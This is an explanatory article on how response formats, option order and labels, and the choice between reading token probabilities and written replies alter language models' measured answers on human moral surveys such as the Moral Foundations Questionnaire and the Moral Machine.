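# How response format changes language models' answers to human moral surveys

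## How is a moral survey written for people given to a language model?

Moral surveys ask people to rate statements about right and wrong, or to choose between two actions in a dilemma. Psychologists have used them for decades, and researchers have more recently begun giving them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In many of these studies, researchers compare the model's answers with those of a human reference sample, the people who answered the same items, and conclude whether the model's moral judgments resemble human ones.

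The conclusion drawn from a model's survey answers can depend partly on things with no moral content, such as the symbol that labels an answer, which option comes first, or how the researcher treats a reply that fits none of the options. A response-format artifact is a change in a measured answer that comes only from how the question must be answered, with its moral content unchanged. People produce such artifacts too, and survey designers know a good deal about them. But giving a paper survey to a model also requires decisions that researchers never had to make for people, and they have made them differently in published studies.

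### The instruments

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on a theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, that sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A common version has 30 items in two halves. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally. In the second, they rate how much they agree with statements, such as that compassion for the suffering is the most crucial virtue. Both halves use Likert items, which are answered on an ordered scale. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) tests six models on the Norwegian edition, which has a six-point scale. Each foundation's score is the sum of its six items, so it ranges from 6 to 36.

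The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale is shorter, with nine statements rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five measure impartial beneficence, the view that one should promote everyone's good even at personal cost. For example, one statement is that a person is morally required to sacrifice their own leg if that is the only way to save another person's life in an emergency. The other four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good.

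The Moral Foundations Vignettes use short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's answers in an exam, instead of general statements. Respondents rate how wrong the behaviour is. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) asked models from six providers to rate 116 of these vignettes on a scale from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

Other instruments use forced choice, where the respondent must pick one of the options and cannot choose a middle position or "it depends". In sacrificial dilemmas, respondents decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The classic example is diverting a runaway trolley from five people onto one. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice under some wordings of the question and against it under others. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment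 about driverless cars, respondents see two versions of an unavoidable crash and choose which should happen, for example whether the car should spare its passengers or the pedestrians in its path. Takemoto (2024) gave chatbots crash scenarios of this kind in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*. For *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,367 two-option scenarios specifically for models. In one of them, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help in ending her life, and the options are to refuse or to assist.

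### How people answer

Human answers to such items also reflect things other than moral opinion. Survey researchers have found that people who read a list of options tend to favour those near the top, while people who hear it read aloud tend to favour those near the end. Some respondents agree with whatever statement they see, including a statement and its opposite. This is called acquiescence, and questionnaires guard against it by wording some items in reverse, so that someone who habitually agrees scores near the middle of the scale. Others answer carelessly, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire includes two extra items to catch them, one with an obviously low answer and one with an obviously high one. The researchers who collected the Norwegian sample dropped 35 inattentive respondents and kept 1,282, of whom 92.2% also passed the somewhat stricter rule that Andersen and Dichas applied.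 Only 33% would have passed a rule requiring the most extreme answer on both items, so the number of people counted as careless depends a lot on the rule the researcher chooses.

### From the printed item to a recorded number

On paper, a participant reads the statement about the leg, looks at a scale with words beside 1, 4 and 7, and marks a number. The survey's designer has already chosen the wording, the scale and the order of the items.

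Researchers who give a survey to a model must first decide how to show the options. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) judged the original scale inadequate because it names only three of the seven answers, and they found that the models' replies differed significantly across versions of the prompt. They therefore wrote six instructions that list every option, and averaged the replies over all six. Some instructions run from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement, some run the other way, and some use words without numbers. Scherrer and colleagues took much the same approach with their scenarios, using three phrasings of the question and both orders of the two actions. Designers of human surveys also choose the direction of a scale, but they do not normally give the same respondent six versions of one item and average the answers. One awkward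 consequence is that the human averages Marraffini's team used come from the original scale, which the team had rejected for the models.

Some systems require more extensive changes to the survey. Delphi, an early model for moral questions, returns a verdict on a described act instead of a rating. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir (2022) therefore turned each statement into two scenarios and compared the verdicts. For a statement about sacrificing one's leg, the scenarios were making the sacrifice and choosing not to.

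The prompt also tells the model what form its reply should take, an instruction that people filling in a paper survey rarely need. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) used a typical template in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, for which they gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models. The template begins by introducing a psychometric questionnaire and instructing the model to answer with a single integer. The questionnaire's own instructions, the scale and the item follow, and the prompt ends with "Your response:". Kirgis also asked for only an option's code but allowed a comment on the line below. Marraffini and colleagues instead let the model reason about the statement before it answered.

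The researcher must also decide who the model should answer as, a question that rarely arises with human respondents. Many models accept a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. Plisiecki and colleagues used no system prompt and compared three framings in the user's message: no stated identity, a prototypical human, and the model as itself. In *Survey Response Generation*, a study of political surveys, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) used the system prompt to tell the model that it was a political scientist predicting someone else's response, which asks for a forecast rather than an opinion.

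How a prompt describes the respondent can change a model's answers a great deal. When Andersen and Dichas described the respondent as an ordinary member of a Norwegian web panel, the answers of the three models that had passed the attention check moved 44% to 77% closer to the Norwegian averages, on a distance that weights each gap by how much people's answers vary. With the scale reversed, the same description raised one model's chance of passing the check from about 30% to about 98%. The description also included instructions to answer honestly and attentively, and a statement that the model held a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians, so it is hard to tell which part caused these changes.

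A person goes through a questionnaire from start to finish and remembers the earlier answers. With a model, the researcher can choose a single-item format (a new conversation for every question), a sequential format (one question after another in the same conversation) or a battery (all questions at once, with one reply). *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) defines these three formats and compares them on 16 questions from an American election survey about warm or cool feelings toward social groups. For the paper's reference model, Llama-3.3-70B, the battery came about 8% closer than the single-item format to the spread of answers within human subgroups, and it took less than half the computing time. Results for smaller models varied, and one did best with the single-item format.

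The battery has worked less well on moral items, at least with small models. When Andersen and Dichas put the whole questionnaire into one prompt, their three Qwen models returned nothing usable, and only Gemma 4 gave readable answers in both scale directions (27 of 32 items in one, 19 in the other). Kirgis asked one question per conversation, as did Scherrer and colleagues. Kirgis points out that this removes any influence of one question on the next. For the people in the reference sample, earlier questions could still affect later answers.

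A model can give different answers to the same prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. The rule may always take the most likely token, or it may draw at random, with a setting called sampling temperature that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If it draws at random, researchers must decide how many times to ask each question. Marraffini and colleagues presented each of nine statements ten times under each of six instructions, which gave 540 replies per model, compared with nine from a human participant.

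Finally, a program or another model has to turn the reply into data. Plisiecki and colleagues used the leading digit when the answer came with extra text, and treated anything unusable or outside the scale as missing. Scherrer and colleagues used matching rules to assign free text to one of the two actions and left out invalid replies. If a scenario in a given phrasing produced no valid replies, they recorded a probability of one half. People also leave survey questions blank, but they seldom answer with a paragraph explaining that both sides have a point, which someone must then code as a 3, a 4 or missing.

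### Reading text and reading probabilities

So far the researcher has let the model write and has read what it wrote. The other method skips the writing. By the end of the prompt the model has already computed a probability for each token that could come next. The researcher looks up the answer symbols, say the digits 1 to 7, ignores every other token, rescales the seven probabilities so that they sum to one, and takes either the likeliest digit or a weighted average:

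$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{7} k \, p_k$$

First-token probabilities are the probabilities a model gives each answer as the first token of its reply. Reading them once takes less compute than sampling many replies. But an average weighted by these probabilities can mislead. If a model puts 60% on 2 and 40% on 6, its score is 3.6, close to the neutral midpoint, even though it would only answer 2 or 6.

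Reading probabilities made sense for older models because, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains, systems such as the original GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that researchers often could not interpret their text. A chat model's most likely first token, however, may be "Sure" or the first word of a refusal. The digits then share the remaining probability, and the most probable digit may not be the one the model goes on to write.

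Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the first-token reading and the written answer disagreed across six chat models and 414 opinion questions. They disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. When the prompt included a sample reply ending in "Answer: C", the first-token reading of the largest Llama 2 was C about 85% of the time, while the written answers were spread more evenly. On the moral-scenario questions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smallest Llama 2 refused every question in writing, but its first-token probabilities still gave answers that could be scored.

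Those models date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but the mechanism still applies, and a model that reasons at length before it answers moves the answer even further from the first token. Ahnert and colleagues dealt with this by reading the first token after the reasoning, and still found that the probability methods were more prone to invalid answers, especially with reasoning models. A compromise, which lets the model generate text but restricts its vocabulary to the valid options, predicted individual voters' answers best in most of their surveys. It also makes refusal impossible, which matters more when a survey is meant to elicit the model's own answer, for example on assisted suicide.

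Collecting answers as written text can also fail. Andersen and Dichas tried this first but gave up because one Norwegian model wrote prose instead of a digit and a small Qwen model mostly repeated the same number. They switched to probabilities, then found that one model almost always gave "1" unless the prompt ended with the Norwegian word for "Answer:". When they tried four such endings on two models, the ranking of the moral foundations mostly stayed the same, but the absolute scores changed.

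Some studies use token probabilities for some models and written answers for others. Kirgis computed a weighted average from the three most likely tokens for xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models. He averaged ten written answers for the rest, because token probabilities were not available for other providers' models. His formula does not rescale the three probabilities to sum to one, so any probability outside the top three is treated as an answer of zero. The error is probably small, but it could bias the study's comparison of providers because it affects only some of them.

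### What counts as matching people

"The model matches people" can mean that its average rating equals the human average, that it ranks the items in the same order, which a correlation measures, or that its answers vary as much as people's do. With a forced choice, it usually means that the model picks what most people pick. A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. The table below gives invented ratings of how wrong four acts are, from 1 (not wrong) to 7 (extremely wrong). Whether a rating falls above or below the midpoint, 4, stands in for the majority choice.

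| | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping extra change from a shop | 2.5 | 4.25 | 5 | 2 |
| Reading a partner's messages | 3.5 | 4.25 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Copying in an exam | 5 | 4.25 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Mocking an injured stranger | 6 | 4.25 | 7 | 5 |
| Average of the four acts | 4.25 | 4.25 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Spread of answers to one act (standard deviation) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
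| Rank correlation with people | – | none | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Same side of the midpoint as people | – | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Model A's ratings have the same average and spread as the human ratings but do not distinguish between the acts. Model B ranks the acts in exactly the same order as people do but rates all of them too harshly. Model C's ratings always fall on the same side as the majority's, but their average is wrong and they put the acts within each pair in the wrong order.

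The three models that failed the attention check of Andersen and Dichas had near-human averages on every foundation, because flat answers around the middle of the scale average out to roughly what people score. Gemma 4, which passed, scored higher on care and fairness than on the other three foundations, as Norwegians do, but its scores on both were about 6 points too high. In the tests of Marraffini and colleagues, GPT-4 matched the human average for impartial beneficence almost exactly (3.64 against 3.65) but was far below it for instrumental harm (2.04 against 3.31).

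Correlation is the easiest of these tests to pass, because it ignores any constant gap between the two sets of ratings. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Dillion and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with human ratings at .95. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a later comparison of two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from the human ones in 52 of the 60 situations. One model used only 9 distinct scores and the other 16, compared with 57 for people. Averaging may explain part of this last difference, since an average over hundreds of people can fall almost anywhere on a scale, while a single reply tends to be a round number.

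The spread of a model's answers is hard to compare with the spread of people's answers. The standard deviation that Marraffini and colleagues report for a model covers different statements, instructions and repeated runs, while the human figure comes from a sample of 282 people. As a stricter test, Andersen and Dichas would have liked to check whether the moral foundations correlate in a model as they do in Norwegians, where people who score high on care also tend to score high on fairness (a correlation of .61). They could not do this because they had asked each item in a new conversation, so there was no way to relate one answer to another.

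## Do rating scales and forced choices give the same moral answer?

A yes-or-no answer shows which side a respondent takes but not how strongly, as a rating would. This matters most when a model's answers vary much less than people's, because a small difference between two average ratings can then become a large difference between two percentages of yes answers.

### Cutting a scale in two

Suppose people rate how acceptable an act is from 1 to 7, and their ratings average 4.3 with a standard deviation of 1.8. A model answers the same item many times and averages 4.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.3. (All these numbers are invented.) The averages differ by 0.2 points, a ninth of the human standard deviation. Now a researcher decides to report approval instead, and counts every rating above 4 as a yes. If the ratings follow a bell-shaped normal curve, the share of yeses is

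$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, $c$ the cut-off and $\Phi(z)$ the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $z$. For people, (4.3 − 4)/1.8 is about 0.17, which gives 57% approval. For the model, (4.5 − 4)/0.3 is about 1.67, which gives 95%. Someone who saw only the percentages would conclude that the model firmly approves of an act that divides people.

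The model's ratings bunch just above the cut-off, while people's ratings spread across the scale and often fall below it. Bunching also makes the model's approval percentage very sensitive to small changes in its average rating. If that average rose from 3.5 to 4.5, the model's approval would jump from 5% to 95%, while the same rise in people's average would increase their approval from 39% to 61%. The cut-off can also hide differences in ratings. A model with an average of 4.05 and the same small spread would approve 57% of the time, the same as people, but more than half of people would rate the act below 3 or above 5, and the model almost never would.

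Usually, though, researchers ask a yes/no question directly, and the respondent decides where yes begins. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, estimated how abruptly models switch from one answer to the other. Ten recent models, in 23 configurations, rated both courses of action in each of 18 dilemmas. Huang turned the ratings into a stance $\theta$ between −1 and 1 and related it to the model's forced choices. Leaving aside the effects of wording and order, the fitted curve is

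$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta/s}}$$

When $s$ is small, a model switches abruptly from one choice to the other as its stance changes. Across the configurations, $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, although all of them used the same sampling temperature. A model with a stance of 0.1, which only slightly favors one side, would have a 97% chance of choosing that side at the smallest $s$ and a 53% chance at the largest. Two models could therefore give identical ratings but choose that side at very different rates in a forced choice.

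Some researchers use binary answers anyway. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), a study of how moral views shift a model's politics, used agree/disagree versions of moral questionnaires because it needed only the direction of each answer, because models often use the middle categories inconsistently, and because they may settle on the middle without engaging with the item. The last concern is serious, since the models that failed Andersen and Dichas's attention check gave flat answers of this kind. But removing the middle option forces a model that would have answered 4 to everything to pick a side, and its pick may have little to do with the item.

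### The same statement, rated or answered yes or no

*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) tested the effect of response format by keeping the statements the same and changing only how models answered them. The 210 value statements included some controversial ones ("Abortion should be a legal option") and some less so ("Thanksgiving should be moved to a different date"). GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B each played survey respondents with a given age, education, political leaning and other traits, usually about 30 respondents per statement, with the same profiles in every condition. In one condition, the model rated its support from 0 to 10. In another, it answered yes for support or no for opposition.

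To compare ratings with yes-or-no answers, Lu and colleagues counted a rating above 5 as support and assigned the 5s at random. Support fell from 74.5% with ratings to 60.7% with yes or no. A reluctance to write "yes" could have caused this drop, so they ran two controls with digits instead of words. Support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and 58.7% when the meanings were swapped. The shift towards opposition remained for every model in both controls, except for Llama when 0 meant support. They also fitted a statistical model to all the answers and found no reliable preference for the digit 1 and no reliable difference between digits and words.

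Lu and colleagues describe the result as a negative bias in binary answers. However, the value statements alone can't show which format is biased. A model that readily gives 6s would also look more supportive on the scale, because each 6 counts as a full yes.

In their second experiment, the models judged the tone of 213 news headlines that eight people had already rated, so the two sets of judgments could be compared. On a six-point scale, the models' ratings showed no systematic lean relative to the human ones. With a binary choice between the neutral labels K and L, the share of positive judgments fell from 39.9% to 24.6%, and the models leaned negative compared with people. So for headlines, the binary format does seem to be the one that introduced the bias. Wording affected the answers more in this task than it had for the value statements. When the question was whether the headline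 was negative, so that "no" meant positive, the share of positive judgments rose to 59.3%.

People may lean the other way. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households in which respondents were 13% more likely to answer yes in a binary format than on a continuous scale. If both tendencies held for the same moral items, a yes/no survey would move the models' and people's answers in opposite directions. This is a conjecture, because the Honduran survey asked other questions and the models were answering as assigned profiles rather than as themselves.

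### When the model may decline to take a side

A forced choice also removes the middle of the scale, which can change the result. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) later asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, pair by pair and in both directions, on two scales that differed only in whether they had a neutral midpoint. The four-point scale, which had no midpoint, again produced a hierarchy of countries. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in 100% of the comparisons, so every country got the same score.

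Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choice produces much of the hierarchy, and warn against calling it a deeply ingrained bias. The two results are compatible, though, because a person who values all lives equally but has to name a country will name one, and may name the same one each time. In that case, the forced choice measures how the model breaks ties, which could still matter if someone used the model for a decision that allows no ties. GPT-4o may also give the egalitarian answer whenever it is available because its training rewarded that answer. The experiment can't settle this, but it rules out treating the four-point result as a measure of how strongly the model values one group over another.

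In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) gave models altruism scenarios with a selfish, a balanced and an altruistic option. Every model chose "Balanced" every time. Because this result couldn't distinguish between models, Andric removed the balanced option and gave 24 models 17 two-option scenarios, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep or donate all of it. The models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time on average, ranging from 48% to 85%. The new format revealed differences between models, but only in what they choose when their usual answer is unavailable, and it would also prevent a person who would donate $20 from giving that answer.

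*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of neutral options, with 24 models. It tests whether the values a model endorses in the abstract (its stated preferences) predict its choices in concrete dilemmas (its revealed preferences). To measure stated preferences, the researchers had the models compare 16 values two at a time, such as privacy and truthfulness. To measure revealed preferences, they had the models choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas about AI systems, where each action served certain values. They then ranked the 16 values from each set of answers and correlated the two rankings.

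The forced version made the model pick a side, while the expanded version also let it answer that the two were equal or that it depended on the situation. In the expanded version, the models gave a neutral answer to between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract questions. They differed more in the dilemmas. Llama models mostly kept choosing a side, some small Mistral models were neutral almost every time, and the smallest Gemma 3 model tested called the options equal in about 70% of cases. The prompt always listed "equal" third and "depends" fourth, so a preference for certain list positions may have contributed.

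Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers before they built the rankings, because these answers create ties that would have left little to correlate. The two rankings agreed much better than under forced choice when neutral answers were allowed only in the abstract questions. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When neutral answers were allowed in the dilemmas as well, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

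Dropping the neutral answers can leave few answers for ranking a model's values. The abstract part produces 1,200 answers per model (240 ordered pairs in five wordings), and each value appears in 150 of them. If 95% of the answers are neutral, 60 remain, or seven or eight per value, and the ranking rests on the few pairs for which the model stated a definite priority. A correlation of 0.7 is good evidence that those priorities carry over to the model's choices, but it is little evidence about the pairs that the researchers dropped. A correlation near zero in the fully expanded version does not mean that the model's choices contradict its stated values, because too few choices may be left to rank anything. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable in that case and recommend that future studies model neutral answers explicitly instead of discarding them.

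Whether more capable models look more consistent also depends on which questions offer neutral options. Among the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, more capable models showed better agreement between stated and revealed preferences when only the abstract questions had neutral options (a correlation of 0.58). The correlation was −0.2 with forced choice throughout and −0.04 with neutral options throughout, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

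Models do not always choose an option that lets them avoid a decision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models and people dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney, with a coin flip as one option. The models chose the coin flip much less often than people did. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, added "Skip" to yes/no questions and "Prefer not to answer" to comparisons. Models did use these options, but adding them rarely changed the preferences in the remaining answers by more than 5 percentage points.

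One possible explanation is that these options mean different things. "No preference" between lives in two countries is itself a moral position, one that most people would defend. "It depends" is a safe reply to an abstract question about privacy and truthfulness, because the right answer usually varies with the circumstances. A coin flip commits the model to leaving a patient's life to chance. Whether a model "hedges" may therefore depend on the neutral option's wording, and a comparison with people needs a human sample that was given the same option in the same words.

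### Do the choices form a ranking?

Ratings always produce a ranking because numbers have an order, but choices between pairs may not. A model may judge act A worse than act B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, in which case no ranking of the three fits its answers. Decision theorists call such choices intransitive. Forced choice has the advantage of being able to reveal these cycles, which a rating scale can never do.

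Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for transitivity: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They used one-sentence scenes from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, each of which violates one of seven principles (authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity). They built six blocks, from the most severe violations to the mildest, each covering all 21 pairs of principles. Each prompt showed two scenes, labelled 1 and 2, and asked which was morally worse, and every pair appeared in both orders. The researchers recorded the first-token probabilities of "1" and "2". This gave 60 sets of 21 probabilities (five models, six blocks and two orders), which they checked against three definitions of a consistent ranking.

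| What the 21 probabilities must satisfy | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking exists, and every choice agrees with it with a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking exists, and every choice agrees with it with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of several rankings could have produced the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The last requirement allows a model to hold several rankings and draw a different one each time, but it still limits how often the model can make each judgment. If 70% of the rankings rate A as worse than B and 70% rate B as worse than C, then at least 40% must do both, and those also rate A as worse than C. A model that judged A worse than C only 30% of the time would fail the requirement.

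The models' choices formed a consistent ranking in 36 of 60 sets, far more than random choices would produce. If a coin had decided each of the 21 choices in a set, a consistent ranking would have appeared about once in 400 sets (7! possible rankings among $2^{21}$ possible patterns). But printing the same pairs in the opposite order changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In one block, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of all in one order and the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest, with a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, but only half of its blocks came out the same in both orders.

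Researchers who average over the two orders, as many do for good reasons, would have missed much of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, four of the five models suddenly had a consistent ranking, and nearly the same one. Physical care came first and loyalty last, as for most people in an earlier human study. For three of the four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. An invented example with three acts shows how this can happen:

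| Probability of judging | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs printed in one order | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Pairs printed in the other order | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

In the top row, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. The second row has the reverse cycle. The averages rank the three in the order A, B, C, which doesn't match either row.

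Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artifact, which may be too strong. Averaging should cancel a preference for the scene printed first, and what remains could be a weak but real tendency that noise obscures in each separate set. Four models are unlikely to converge on almost the same order by chance. But differences in severity could also explain why the models agree with one another and with people. In every block, people rated the scenes about physical care as more severe than those about loyalty, and the models may simply have picked the more severe scene. The shared ranking would then reflect these particular scenes, not the principles behind them. The models also answered before any reasoning, so the test doesn't show whether a model that reasons first would be more consistent.

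### A different format or a different question?

Disagreements between published results from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and those from the vignettes cannot be cleanly attributed to format, because the two also differ in content and scale. For authority, the questionnaire covers general principles of respect and obedience, while one of the vignettes that Kirgis used describes a girl who ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew. A person or a model can rate respect for authority as very important and still rate her behavior as only mildly wrong. The questionnaire's scales measure relevance and agreement, while the vignettes' scale measures wrongness. Giving the same models the same vignettes twice, once to rate singly and once to compare in pairs, would be a cleaner test.

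Studies that use the questionnaire may not all pose the same questions. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024) describes its version as running from "Not at all like me" to "Very much like me". This scale still has six points, but the model uses it to describe itself instead of giving a moral opinion.

The altruism study has the same weakness. Andric also had the models rate their own altruism on 15 items from 1 to 7. The average of 5.65 is 77.5% of the way up the scale, but the models chose the altruistic option in only 65.6% of the forced choices, so Andric concludes that they overstate their altruism. But the rating items are about the model itself, while in the scenarios it advises a friend. The two percentages also have different units. The share of altruistic choices depends on how demanding the 17 scenarios are, and more demanding ones would presumably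 have lowered it without any change in the models.

Adding options can change the content too. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) had models decide whether to follow an action tied to one moral foundation, and then choose among actions tied to two, three or all six. A model choosing at random would pick the care action half the time when it is one of two options and a sixth of the time when it is one of six, so the raw percentages are not comparable. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) adds a compromise and a reframed solution to each dilemma, which gives models new actions to choose from rather than new ways to report an opinion about the old ones. The study collected human answers to the two-option and four-option versions from separate groups, so each version has its own human reference sample.

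### Which way does the effect go?

Researchers disagree on this. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, summarizes their findings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' forced choices in surveys were close to random after correcting for the order and labels of the options, which suggests that the apparent opinions were partly a product of the format. Kabir and colleagues found stronger signs of cultural alignment when models could answer freely, so in their view the closed format had obscured some of that alignment. Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers across multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

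The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Lu and colleagues measured the level of support, which fell. Ratings and binary answers in the same data still correlated across statements, so a study that reported only correlations would have missed the drop. Khan and colleagues measured cultural preferences in a hiring exercise, where comparing two cover letters directly gave more extreme scores than rating each letter separately. Changing the scale from four points to five or six had a smaller effect, though it was still statistically reliable for most of the cultural dimensions.

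Response format can also change which model's answers are closest to people's. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small models 158 survey questions on gender as multiple choice, as agreement scales of 2 to 10 points, and as open questions. Mistral 7B was closest to the human answers in the multiple-choice and open formats but furthest from them on the scales, and the reverse was true of Gemma 12B. The researchers point out that their scales also changed the task, since a model can agree with several statements but can select only one option. Their comparison of scale lengths avoids this problem, and in it the two-point scale's results differed from those of all the other scales.

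Format made less difference when researchers compared patterns of answers within a single model. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either chose one of three ways of handling its emotions or rated all three from 1 to 5. The characters' personalities were linked to their strategies in largely the same way in both formats. That study didn't use moral items, but Huang found a similar pattern with moral dilemmas. When models stated their decisions in their own words, those decisions correlated closely across the dilemmas with their ratings and with their binary answers, once the binary answers were balanced for wording and order (the median correlation was 0.87 in both cases). A single yes/no question without that balancing may not match as well. Rating scales also have artifacts, which is why Marraffini and colleagues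 averaged over reversed versions.

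## Does the order or labelling of the options change the answer?

When a model is given two options, one has to come first and each needs a label, such as "A" or "Case 1". An order effect is a change in answers caused by an option's position, and a label effect is a change caused by its label. Either can be mistaken for a moral preference when options that share a moral feature also tend to share a position or label. This happened in a 2024 study of chatbots and driverless cars, and a replication a year later traced how it happened.

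### The Moral Machine for chatbots

The original Moral Machine collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries, who tended to save humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. For *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto wrote a program that generated 50,000 text scenarios of the same kind. In one example, the brakes fail on a driverless car carrying a man, a woman and a boy. In Case 1 the car drives on and kills three elderly people crossing on a red signal, sparing the passengers. In Case 2 it swerves into a barrier, killing the passengers and sparing the pedestrians. The prompt asks which case is better. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small Llama 2 chat model answered all the scenarios, and GPT-4 answered 10,000 because of the cost.

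Each scenario contrasts the two groups on one of six attributes: number, species, age, social status, fitness or gender. Scenarios also vary in whether the car swerves, whether passengers or pedestrians are at risk, and who is crossing legally. Takemoto measured preferences with the average marginal component effect, a statistic from surveys in which people choose between randomly composed options. For group size it is

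$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{larger group}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{smaller group})$$

A model that saves the larger group in 80% of these scenarios saves the smaller one in 20%, so its effect is 0.6. A model that ignores group size has an effect of 0. Everything else about the scenarios also varies, including the case number, and these differences cancel out of the average only if the program has spread them evenly over both groups.

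People and models each get nine such values, one per attribute, and the distance between the two sets shows how far a model is from people:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}\left(\Delta P_i^{\text{model}} - \Delta P_i^{\text{people}}\right)^2}$$

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the preferences closest to people's, and both strongly preferred to save more lives and to save humans over pets. PaLM 2's preferences were the furthest from people's, and it slightly favoured saving smaller groups. Every model except Llama 2 mildly preferred to save less fit people over athletes, whereas people prefer to save the athletes. Takemoto concluded that the models broadly share human preferences but are more uncompromising about some of them.

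### New names for the same cases

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 2 and got nearly identical results. They then asked the same 50,000 questions in three other forms. One swapped the labels without moving the scenarios, so that "Case 2" came first, and another swapped only the scenarios. The third replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

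Llama 2's choice of scenario changed with the labels, which would not happen if it decided by content. When the options were labelled with letters, it almost always chose "(B)" or gave an unusable reply, typically that it could not choose. Switching to letters almost completely reversed its measured preferences. When the case names were swapped, it strongly preferred "Case 1" whatever that case contained.

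That reversal was puzzling because a model that always answers "(B)" should show no preferences in a well-designed experiment, where each kind of group appears as option (B) half of the time. Oh and Demberg therefore counted which groups the program had put in each position.

### The flaw in the scenario generator

Choosing Case 1 would have saved the larger group in 6,256 of 8,342 scenarios (75%) and the smaller group in the other 2,086. A model that always picked Case 1 would therefore have a measured preference of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for saving the larger group, not far below the human value of about 0.7. The other five attributes had the same imbalance, which Oh and Demberg removed in their own version of the program.

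| Attribute | Group that Case 1 usually saved | Share of scenarios, original program | Share, corrected program | Group people prefer to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Larger group | 75.0% | 49.0% | Larger group |
| Species | Pets | 75.5% | 49.6% | Humans |
| Age | Old | 75.5% | 49.9% | Young |
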